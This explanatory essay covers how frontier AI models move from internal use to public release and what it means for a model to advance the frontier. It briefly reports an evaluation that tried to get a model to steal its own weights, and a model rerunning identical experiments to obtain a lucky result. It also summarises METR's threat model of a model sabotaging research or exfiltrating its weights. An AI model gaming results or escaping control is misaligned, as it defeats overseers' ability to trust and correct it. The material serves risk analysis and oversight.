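# From internal use to public release: when does a frontier AI model advance the frontier?

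## The stages between training and public launch

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. "General-purpose" means that one model can write prose, program, answer scientific questions and operate other software. Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic launched in November 2026, is an example. Some definitions are stricter. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, limits the term to models that "significantly advance capabilities" beyond the state of the art, which excludes a model that only equals the best existing one.

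A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. Developers set them in two phases. In pre-training, the model processes huge quantities of text and other data for weeks or months. Post-training then turns the result into a usable assistant. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computer chips can run the model. Everyone else needs access to the developer's servers, usually through an app, a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests.

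The release of a model is a series of decisions about who may use it and on what terms, though news reports tend to give a single date. The first of these decisions can come long before any announcement. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

### The usual sequence

The engineers who train a new model are the first to run it. They periodically save a copy of the unfinished weights, called a checkpoint or snapshot, and test it to see how training is going and to estimate what the finished model will be able to do. Safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks) may be partly or wholly missing at this point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of those models, mentions a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Such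 a version lets evaluators measure what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

The developer then uses the model inside the company, a step known as internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the important uses as AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining the company's own infrastructure. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its programming agent, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases. Company policy sets the terms of internal use, and outsiders know little about the safeguards. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that the internal version may have different safeguards and permissions from the one customers later receive.

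Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. Charnock and colleagues deliberately drop "exclusively" and count any model that a developer uses for tasks that materially shape its research, development or infrastructure, whether or not customers can use it too. Their definition better fits what happens after a launch, when staff can go on using the same model to build the next one. Under the stricter definition, internal deployment would end on launch day even if nothing inside the company had changed. Under the broader one, whether a model is internally deployed is a separate question from whether it is unreleased, meaning that the public cannot use it.

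External testers usually come in shortly before launch. Many are red teamers, who deliberately attack a model to find out what harm it can do and how its safeguards fail. They work for organizations such as the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, and they receive the model only to evaluate it. A company can protect itself with non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and logs of what the testers do, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Testers often have little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's safeguards depend on the test. Anthropic has outside evaluators examine versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

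Government testers do similar work. The best known are the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic and OpenAI gave both bodies non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen requests and answers, and used the weaknesses they found to strengthen those filters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the two bodies as examples of unusually deep access, but notes that developers generally still decide what access outsiders get.

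In an enterprise preview, selected business customers get the model before the general launch. This is often the first time anyone outside the developer uses it for their own work. The developer keeps the weights, so it can cut customers off, and its rules against prohibited uses still apply. Early access is sometimes limited to a narrow purpose. In 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity only.

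A trusted-access program gives users whom the developer or a government has vetted a model, or a less restricted version of one, that other people cannot use. Anthropic runs two such programs, one for the life sciences and one for cybersecurity. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it invites organizations in those fields to apply for access to Mythos, which lacks some of Fable's safeguards.

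General availability is what most people mean by release. Any member of the public or ordinary customer can use the model if they accept the developer's usage policy and, in many cases, pay. Through the API, Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends and $40 per million that the model generates. Safeguards are usually strictest at this stage. Anthropic accepted that the filters on Fable 5.1 would block some harmless requests.

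As a last step, a developer can publish the model's weights for download. Users of an open-weight model run it on their own or rented machines, for purposes the developer cannot check. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can update the filters, monitor usage, revoke access or shut the system down. It loses this control once people download the weights, because they can copy, modify and redistribute the model without the developer seeing. The same paper cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, so developers seldom release the weights of a model still at the frontier.

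### Skipped, merged and reversed stages

Few models pass through all eight stages in that order. Some are only ever used inside the company that developed them. Anthropic gave outside partners access to Claude Mythos Preview and published a system card for it, but did not make it generally available. A developer can also skip outside testing before launch. Evaluators can then test only the commercial product, whose guardrails may hide the model's full capabilities and whose rate limits may leave too few results for sound statistics.

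Stages can merge, with trusted access coming alongside general availability instead of before it. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic presented two models with identical weights together: Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users.

The developer does not always control the order of these stages. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, as Solaiman recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A release can also be reversed. Anthropic pulled earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives, as Gangwar (2026) mentions in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*.

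### Five things that vary separately

At least five things change between training and public launch, and they do not all change together, so the number of people with access does not fully describe the stages.

The number of users is the most obvious difference between the stages, but even that need not grow at every step, since a large company's staff can outnumber the external testers who come next. People who are allowed to use a model may also be unable to. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a component available, from access, which also depends on money, hardware, usable software and documentation. Anyone could download Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, but running it locally took at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more.

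Users' purposes can differ even when everything else is the same. An engineer building the next model, a tester looking for dangerous abilities and an insurer sorting claims may all send requests to the same weights.

Depth of access is how much of a model's inner workings a user can see or change. With black-box access, a person can send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets a tester see the model's internal activations and fine-tune it (train it further). A few white-box testers can therefore learn things about a model that millions of ordinary users could not. Most outside testers get black-box access, and rarely more than a few weeks before launch. Developers have a commercial reason to limit the depth of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that an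 evaluator could work out a model's size and parts of its design from the next-word probabilities alone.

Safeguards tend to tighten as the number of users grows. The helpful-only version has few users and no safeguards, vetted organizations get a version with relaxed safeguards, and the general public gets the version with the strictest ones. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download them and try to disable their safeguards.

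A developer can use a model for months in secret. It can also announce a model that nobody outside the company can try, as DeepMind did with its language model Gopher. Competitors then learn that the result is possible.

### Two earlier scales

Solaiman's gradient was an early attempt to put such differences in order. It draws on generative AI systems that developers publicized between 2018 and 2022, and it has six levels:

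- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer, or outside one group within it, can use any part of the system;
- gradual or staged access, where the developer releases the system in steps over a set period;
- hosted access, where users reach the model through a simple interface on the developer's servers;
- cloud-based or API access, which allows more research and sometimes fine-tuning;
- downloadable access, where users can obtain the model itself;
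- fully open, where they can obtain everything, training data included.

For the hosted, API and downloadable levels, Solaiman adds a further choice between admitting selected people and admitting the public. The gradient works well for comparing products after launch, but it is coarse for the months before, when a frontier model may already be in heavy use. "Fully closed" covers a secret model known to one team, a model that the whole staff uses every day, and a model that the company has described in a published paper. External testers have no level of their own. Partnership on AI mentions them, but groups them with the developer's staff under "closed development".

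Solaiman's example of staged release is GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 in a post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), and reported record scores on several language benchmarks. The company withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Instead, it published a technical paper and a version with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, including its weights, in November.

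By August, four partner research institutions were already studying the unreleased full model. Among them, Cornell University examined how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how terrorists and extremists might exploit the model. Readers in the Cornell study gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version, and OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

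MIT Technology Review reported in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that some researchers considered the delay a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so the ability to build such a model did not stay rare for long despite the delay, although nobody had yet published one of that size. In November the company reported no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean either that the precaution worked or that there had been little to guard against.

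The meaning of "staged release" has changed since 2019, when each stage made the weights of a larger model public. With today's closed models, the developer more often gives access to one finished model to more people at each stage, while keeping the weights on its servers.

It is hard to say when GPT-2 advanced the frontier. It had achieved record scores by February, when the public could use only a version less than a tenth of its size. Partners could run the full model months before everyone else. By November, when anyone could download the full model, other developers had released larger ones. A frontier model in 2026 can pass through more stages than GPT-2 did. Some developers have made promises about the frontier, and it is unclear which stage would break a promise not to advance it.

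## What it means for a model to advance the frontier

GPT-2's advance is hard to date because "advancing the frontier" can refer to at least five events. The new model may be more capable than any before it. It may speed up work on its successors. Rivals may learn from it, people outside the company may use it to do things they could not do before, and competitors, investors or governments may change their plans because of it. These events can happen months apart, and a model can cause some without the others.

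The word "frontier" has no agreed meaning. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several competing definitions, including one that describes frontier AI as mere hype. Under the broader definitions, a model that only matches the best existing one is a frontier model but does not advance the frontier.

### Existence and research feedback

A model advances the frontier as soon as it exists if it scores higher on a chosen measure of capability than every other model in existence, including those that developers keep secret. This can happen as early as training, because an unfinished checkpoint can beat the previous highest score. Announcing or launching the model later does not make it more capable.

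Whether a model advances the frontier depends on the measure, since one model can lead in mathematics and another in programming. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that could perform at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. Delaney and Acharya (2025) pointed out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the public would not get that model for months. The unreleased model probably set the frontier in mathematics.

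A developer may not know whether it has advanced the frontier in this sense, because it can measure its own model but F also includes its rivals' secret models. METR, the non-profit evaluator, had unusually wide access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models, but this access covered only a few weeks and no other developers.

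Research feedback is the use of a model to speed up the building of its successors. A model advances the frontier in this sense if its developer can finish the next model sooner with it than with the best other tools available. The earliest stage at which this can happen is internal deployment. Charnock and colleagues propose that internal deployment includes any use that materially shapes research. Under that definition, research feedback and internal deployment begin together, sometimes with an unfinished checkpoint. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described Claude as playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". METR (2026) found that AI agents did significant engineering work inside AI companies.

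A model can speed up research without achieving a record score. A cheap, fast model that is good at finding bugs could save researchers more time than a slightly more capable model that costs ten times as much to run.

### Knowledge, access and competitive pressure

A model advances the frontier of knowledge when a rival learns something from it about building capable models. The rival may learn only that a result is possible, or it may also learn how to achieve it. Knowing that a result is possible is valuable on its own, because a company that has seen a competitor succeed can spend money on the same goal with less fear that it is out of reach. OpenAI's mathematics model gave competitors this knowledge while nobody outside the company could try it.

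Rivals usually learn of a new capability when the developer announces it, but a leak or theft can reveal it at any time from training onward. Delaney and Acharya recount that in 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. Some researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected insiders to leak milestones, and mentioned a culture of boasting about capabilities. External testers also find out early, but they are not rivals, and non-disclosure agreements can stop them from sharing what they learn.

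Access concerns what people outside the developer can do. For any one person, let A(t) be the score of the best model they can use for their own work at time t. A new model advances the frontier for that person on the day they can first use it this way, if it scores higher than A. The earliest stage at which this happens is normally the enterprise preview. External testers use the model sooner, but only to evaluate it, not for their own work. For simplicity, the definition ignores safeguards, but a filter that blocks all requests about hacking would prevent customers from using the model's hacking ability.

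A model creates competitive pressure when a rival, an investor or a government changes its plans because of it, for example by bringing forward a launch, moving money or proposing a law. People react to what they believe about a model, so pressure can begin as soon as outsiders hear of it, usually when it is announced, though a credible rumor during training could be enough. *The End of AI Exponentiation* (2026) describes each major release as pressuring competing laboratories to show greater capability, efficiency or market relevance.

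Efficiency belongs on that list, because a model can cause alarm without setting a record. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 rivaled OpenAI's o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Many people called the release a "Sputnik moment" for American AI leadership, according to Just Security.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of competition between AI firms, links competitive pressure to deployment. In the model, a firm's internal progress becomes visible to its rival and starts to earn profit only after a lag. A longer lag lets the firm build a larger lead before the rival can respond. But a real firm can reveal a capability by announcing it long before a product based on it earns any money.

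### Degrees and dependence on rivals

A model's existence advances the frontier if it beats the previous record on a chosen measure, whether by a large or small margin. Each rival also either knows that such a result is possible or does not. But rivals can know more or less about how to achieve it, since test scores reveal less than a technical paper, and a paper reveals less than the weights.

Research feedback, access and competitive pressure all vary in degree. A model may save its developer a day or half a year, and a rival may respond by moving a launch forward a week or by doubling its budget. Access is especially hard to measure because it depends on both how many people can use the model and how much each of them gains. A preview might help fifty companies a great deal, while a launch might help a hundred million people a little. Which is the greater advance depends on how one weighs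 the number of users against the gain to each.

How much a launch expands access depends most on what rivals have already released. If the public can already use an equally capable model from another company, the launch gives most people nothing new except perhaps a lower price. A model that would be a large advance in March could therefore be none in June if a rival released an equally capable one in between. Competitive pressure also depends on rivals' releases, but less so, as the reaction to DeepSeek's R1 showed.

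Existence depends on what rivals have built, whether or not they have released or disclosed it. The knowledge that something is possible depends on what each rival has already seen or achieved, including in secret. Research feedback depends only slightly on releases. A competitor's public model may give the developer's staff another useful tool and so reduce the difference their own model makes.

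### Distillation

Distillation is the clearest way that access to one model can make another more capable. A developer sends many requests to a stronger model, the "teacher", and saves the answers. It then trains a weaker model, the "student", to produce similar answers. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities without its developer having the teacher's weights, and at a fraction of the cost of developing those abilities independently. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

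AI developers object when rivals use their models' outputs for training. The largest such campaign that Anthropic has measured came from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. According to Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026), Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, an average of about 1.6 million a day. At its peak, the campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The operators wanted the step-by-step reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Alibaba used what they collected to help train its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. Alibaba also used Claude to develop infrastructure for its own AI research, so access to the model gave a rival a form of research feedback as well as training data.

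Distillation can begin almost as soon as a model becomes available. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had already described three smaller campaigns, totaling about 16 million exchanges. One, by the Chinese company MiniMax, was still running when Anthropic released a new model. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to that model.

Restricted access seems to prevent this. All the campaigns Anthropic reported in September targeted generally available models, and the company had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public could not use. Anthropic could have missed some attacks, but thousands of fake accounts are of little use against a model open only to selected organizations. Safeguards can also limit what a rival gets. Zhipu, a Chinese company that uses the name Z.ai abroad, tried to copy the cybersecurity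 abilities of Anthropic's Fable model. It gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded its attacks, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model.

The number of exchanges does not show how much capability a rival gained. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can significantly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The NSA, CISA and FBI reached a similar conclusion in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six Chinese firms and judged that those that distill American models at this scale have "significantly shorter" development timelines. For example, they reported that Moonshot AI had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

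Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and the American government has a strategic one. Both accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to its covert use on this scale, through proxies and in breach of the American companies' terms.

Distillation can also distort competitive pressure. The agencies called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data the company had extracted from American models. If they are right, part of the alarm in early 2025 rested on a false impression of how cheaply a rival could reach the frontier. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market flotations, told Fortune (2026) that Alibaba's campaign could help Anthropic's flotation by making the company look strategically important. The campaign could also lead investors to doubt Anthropic's future profits.

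A developer can keep a model private and still release part of its capability by distilling it into another model. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected companies to train a large model, keep it private to limit costs and stop rivals from distilling it, and offer customers cheaper models distilled from it. The large model would then advance public access only partly, through the distilled models.

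### How far open-weight models lag

The lag between closed and open-weight models roughly shows how long a capability stays under its developers' control. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That is shorter than the six months to a year mentioned earlier, but slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025 for the period since January 2023.

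Epoch measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that model. It then counted the days since that date. The average gap in ECI scores was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

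The four-month figure uses a lenient definition of catching up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months.

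How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier also differs between tasks. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. A month earlier it had found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, gives a lag of four to seven months on AISI's own hacking tests, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI treats this lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

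Benchmarks may overstate the capabilities of open-weight models. Epoch notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

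All these comparisons start the clock when a developer makes a closed model available, which can be long after training ends. Suppose that the developer of a closed model holds it for h days between the end of training and release, and that the developer of an equal open-weight model holds its own for k days. The time between the dates on which the two models came into existence is then:

real lag = measured lag + h − k

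If a closed model today waited six months for release, as GPT-4 did, and an open-weight developer released an equal model as soon as it was trained, a measured lag of four months would mean a real lag of ten. If the open-weight developer also waited two months, the real lag would be eight. We can't tell how long either developer waited (h and k) from release dates alone, so a change in the measured lag could come from faster imitation or from a change in how long companies wait.

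The formula works only for models that are eventually released. Epoch's estimate includes only models with enough public test results for an ECI score, and Epoch warns that the estimate may be too low because leading companies do not always release their most capable models. For example, its data include an AI co-mathematician from Google DeepMind that is marked "Unreleased" and has no score, so it cannot affect the lag, however capable it is.

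Companies may keep more models out of public view in future. Of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question in *AI Researchers' Views*, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public deployment. Delaney and Acharya give a commercial reason, which is that a company selling such a model would give competitors the tool that speeds up its own work. Twenty people is a small sample, and economic pressure to sell AI capabilities also came up in the interviews. But if those who expect internal deployment are right, the measured lag could shrink even as the real gap between the best internal models and everyone else's grows.

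### A worked example

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on day 0, and it is better than any other in the world. Staff start using it on day 10, and external testers get it on day 30. On day 52 the company announces the model, publishes its test scores but not its methods, and gives 50 business partners access. The public gets it on day 150. In a second version, everything is the same except that a rival finishes training an equal model some time after day 0 and releases it publicly on day 100. Nobody leaks anything in either version.

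| Sense | No rival release | Rival releases an equal model on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Research feedback | From day 10 | From day 10 |
| Knowledge | Day 52 | Day 52 |
| Access | Day 52 for 50 partners; day 150 for the public | Day 52 for 50 partners; day 100 for the public, through the rival's model |
| Competitive pressure | From day 52, probably with more on day 150 | From day 52; on day 100 the rival puts pressure on the developer in turn |

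Without the rival, public access is the only advance that does not happen until day 150. By then the developer's staff have used the model for 140 days, and competitors have known about it and the partners have worked with it for 98 days. The table omits day 30 because testers may only evaluate the model. If any outside use counted as access, access would begin on that day instead.

The rival's release changes the date of public access and who is responsible for that access, but it doesn't change the first date in any other row. The developer's launch on day 150 now gives the public no new level of capability, although customers may prefer the model's price or safeguards. If the developer had promised never to launch a model better than those already on the market, launching on day 99 would have broken that promise, but launching on day 150 would not.

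The first row would also change if the rival had finished its equal model before day 0 and kept it secret. The developer's model would then only have matched the best in the world, so there would have been no advance in existence. The developer might not have suspected this until day 100.

The example also shows how measuring lag from the first public release can mislead. Suppose a third company publishes the weights of an equally capable model on day 270. Its measured lag is 120 days in the first version and 170 days in the second, even though in both versions it released its model 270 days after a model of that capability first existed.

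Similarly, in April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began, from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview, while OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available through its API on April 23. The comparison holds even if the two models were not equally capable. Ordinary customers gained new capability only from GPT-5.5, but both models contributed to the international warnings about cyber risk that followed.

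## Use inside the company that built the model

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, before the company's partners got the model in April. How much this early use speeds up work on the next model depends on what the staff use the model for.

### What staff do with an unreleased model

Much of the internal use is ordinary engineering. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gives several examples. One employee worked with the model to simplify an agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. Another asked it for a tutorial on adapting graphics-chip techniques to a different kind of chip. A researcher told it to shut down an evaluation that no longer produced useful results.

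Models also help run experiments. In machine learning, this usually means writing the code for a small training run, starting it, reading the results and deciding what to try next. Before release, outside partners tried Mythos Preview on an unpublished research problem. The model found four of the five key insights behind the known solution, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model, had found two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to come up with, build and test those four ideas. However, the problem suited AI unusually well because it was clearly defined and gave quick feedback.

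A third use is generating training data. A model can write problems, worked answers or practice conversations. Software or another model can then discard the bad ones, and the successor trains on the rest. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on data that other models had generated. Training on data from the developer's own models resembles distillation by a rival, except that the developer needs no fake accounts and can collect the full step-by-step reasoning.

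Staff also use one model to evaluate another. Anthropic built a test of Mythos Preview's hacking ability from 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Claude also searched internal reports for examples of Mythos Preview's mistakes, and people checked the results.

Some of those mistakes show why the model could not take over a researcher's job. After speeding up a piece of code, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. The employee who wanted the chip tutorial asked the model twice to check its facts and still found errors. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers, especially the senior ones, even though the model had beaten the company's thresholds for top human performance on a set of automated research tasks.

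Developers have a strong reason to use their best models this way, because AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable workers. Stix and colleagues argue that automating this research lets the leading company extend its lead. They expect companies to keep some of the most capable systems internal for as long as those systems are in use.

### Two definitions of internal deployment

Stix and colleagues' definition requires exclusive access to the model. Charnock and colleagues' definition depends instead on the work the model does, and they call the kinds of work that count "privileged tasks". Both definitions cover the simplest case, a model that only the developer's staff can use and that they use to build the next one. The definitions differ on models that other people can use too.

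The exclusive definition has trouble with a public model that also helps to build its successor, as OpenAI's Codex did. Launching the model doesn't change its opportunity to introduce a flaw into its successor or the time it saves the engineers. Charnock and colleagues' definition is more sensible here because it treats the model's internal deployment as continuing after the launch.

Stix and colleagues apply the exclusive definition to AI systems, which include prompts and databases as well as the weights. Staff may have a version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the one on sale, and a defender of the definition could count that version as a separate system that is still exclusive to the company. But someone then has to decide how different two versions must be to count as separate systems. If a new prompt is enough, almost any internal use can pass as exclusive. If a larger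 change is required, the problem returns whenever staff and customers use similar versions.

Exclusivity still matters because outsiders cannot test a model they cannot use, so they rely on the developer for most of what they know about its abilities. Charnock and colleagues accept that this makes it harder to judge, for example, what a thief could do with the model, but they treat this difficulty as a separate problem from internal deployment.

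The two definitions and public access can come apart in several ways:

| Case | Exclusive to the developer | Used for privileged tasks | Open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only staff can use a model, and they use it for AI research | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same model, after a few outside pilot users get access | No | Yes | No |
| A public model helps to build its successor | No | Yes | Yes |
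| Only the sales team can use a model, to draft emails | Yes | No | No |

Mythos Preview seems to have moved from the first row to the second. Anthropic shared early versions with some external pilot users, so on a strict reading the model's internal deployment ended when the first of those users got access, although Anthropic's staff used it as before. The sales team's model, by contrast, meets the exclusive definition but does nothing to speed up research.

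Research feedback depends on whether the developer uses a model for privileged tasks. The internal-public gap is the lead of a developer's best internal model over the best model the public can use. A launch can close this gap in a day without reducing research feedback.

### How long the internal stage lasts

OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for roughly six months before its public release in March 2023. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a more recent paper by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says that developers usually use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it.

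Anthropic has published the dates for Mythos Preview. Staff had been able to use earlier models as soon as a version looked ready, but results during training suggested that this one would be unusually capable, so the company added a 24-hour review before wide internal use. During the review, only a small group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it away from internal tools that let it act on the company's computers. Specialists ran about a dozen assessments at once, including trying to get the model to steal its own weights and replaying a week of real requests from the company's programmers. The first version passed and became available for internal use on February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on April 7.

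The six months for GPT-4 and the six weeks for Mythos Preview measure slightly different things. GPT-4's internal stage ended with a public launch, while Mythos Preview's ended with an announcement and access for partners under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber-defense program. Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available, so the company's lead over the public did not end with a launch of that model. The starting points are also uncertain, because staff can begin with an unfinished version. Anthropic's employees got an early version in February, and the company changed the training several times after seeing how such versions behaved.

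A short internal stage can produce as much research feedback as a longer one, or more. A company can run many copies of a model at the same time, and Mythos Preview could carry out long programming tasks that GPT-4 could not. Mythos Preview may have saved its developer more work in six weeks than GPT-4 saved its developer in six months.

### Productivity and the pace of progress

Anthropic surveyed its technical staff on how much Mythos Preview raised their productivity compared with no AI help. The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean was about 4×. A geometric mean multiplies *n* answers together and takes the *n*th root, which keeps a few very high answers from dominating the result. If three people answered 2×, 4× and 32×, the ordinary average would be about 12.7× and the geometric mean about 6.3×.

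People are not very good at estimating such effects. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey on the use of Opus 4.6 and considered it weak evidence. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions, and its own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but partly because of other evidence. The review does not cover the 4× figure, but that figure also depends on people judging their own productivity, which is difficult.

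A separate survey asked 18 employees about Mythos Preview's strengths and limits. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that discussing the question with the respondents would lower these numbers, as it had with the previous model.

Even if 4× is accurate, it includes any gains from the earlier Claude models that staff had before February 24. If those models already made staff 2.5 times as productive as they would be without AI, Mythos Preview's own contribution would be 4 ÷ 2.5, or 1.6×. This smaller number is the relevant one for research feedback, which is measured against the best other tools available.

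Speeding up staff also does not speed up research as a whole by the same factor. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four for staff work and six for training runs on a fixed number of chips. If a model makes the staff four times as fast, their work takes one week and the project takes seven, so the project is only about 1.4 times as fast. The company could use the freed staff time to try more ideas, but each promising one would need chips for a larger test.

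Anthropic made a similar adjustment using the elasticity of progress, a measure of how strongly progress responds to the output of researchers. In its simplest form, with *u* for the increase in productivity and *e* for the elasticity, the calculation is:

progress multiplier = *u*^*e*

Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview sped up overall progress by a factor of less than 2, and that doubling the pace through productivity alone would take an increase roughly ten times as large as the 4× it saw, or about 40×. If the elasticity *e* of progress with respect to productivity is constant, then 40^*e* = 2, so *e* is about 0.19 and a 4× increase in productivity speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.3. A year's progress would then take a little over nine months. This calculation is rough, since Anthropic stated only that the factor was below 2.

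A multiplier of 1.3 would be far below the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is roughly two years of progress in one, but it would still be substantial research feedback. METR made a related point when it criticized the company's earlier report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before fully automating it.

Anthropic also tried to measure the pace of progress directly. It made its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, partly from private benchmarks, and plotted its best models' scores over time. Scores rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the later period as in the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic divided the two. The company attributed the increase to human research, because the people behind the main advances said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic considered these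 interviews its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public because the details of the research were commercially sensitive.

Earlier models could have contributed to progress up to the completion of Mythos Preview, but Mythos Preview itself could have contributed hardly any of it. Its effect would appear in later models. In the first weeks of internal use, some claims circulated at Anthropic that the model had made major research contributions on its own. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, or different in kind.

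All these figures describe a single company. If a developer that is a year behind starts to work twice as fast, its models improve sooner, but it does not advance the frontier until it overtakes the leader.

### Risks outside the company

People outside a company can face risks from a model long before they can use it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) contrasts powerful AI models with products such as cars and toys. Testing those products before they go on sale makes sense because the main danger is to the buyer, but merely possessing a powerful model or using it internally can endanger the public. A thief could steal the weights and use the model for attacks, employees could secretly misuse it, or the model itself could pursue goals that nobody intended, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers.

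A test shortly before launch comes too late to prevent any of this during the months of internal use. A company can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist. METR therefore recommended testing for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and securing one model's weights before developing a more powerful model. It also wanted companies to publish how they manage these risks, since the public otherwise bears them without knowing or consenting. METR acknowledged that secrecy gives some protection against theft, and that testing before launch is still necessary for other dangers.

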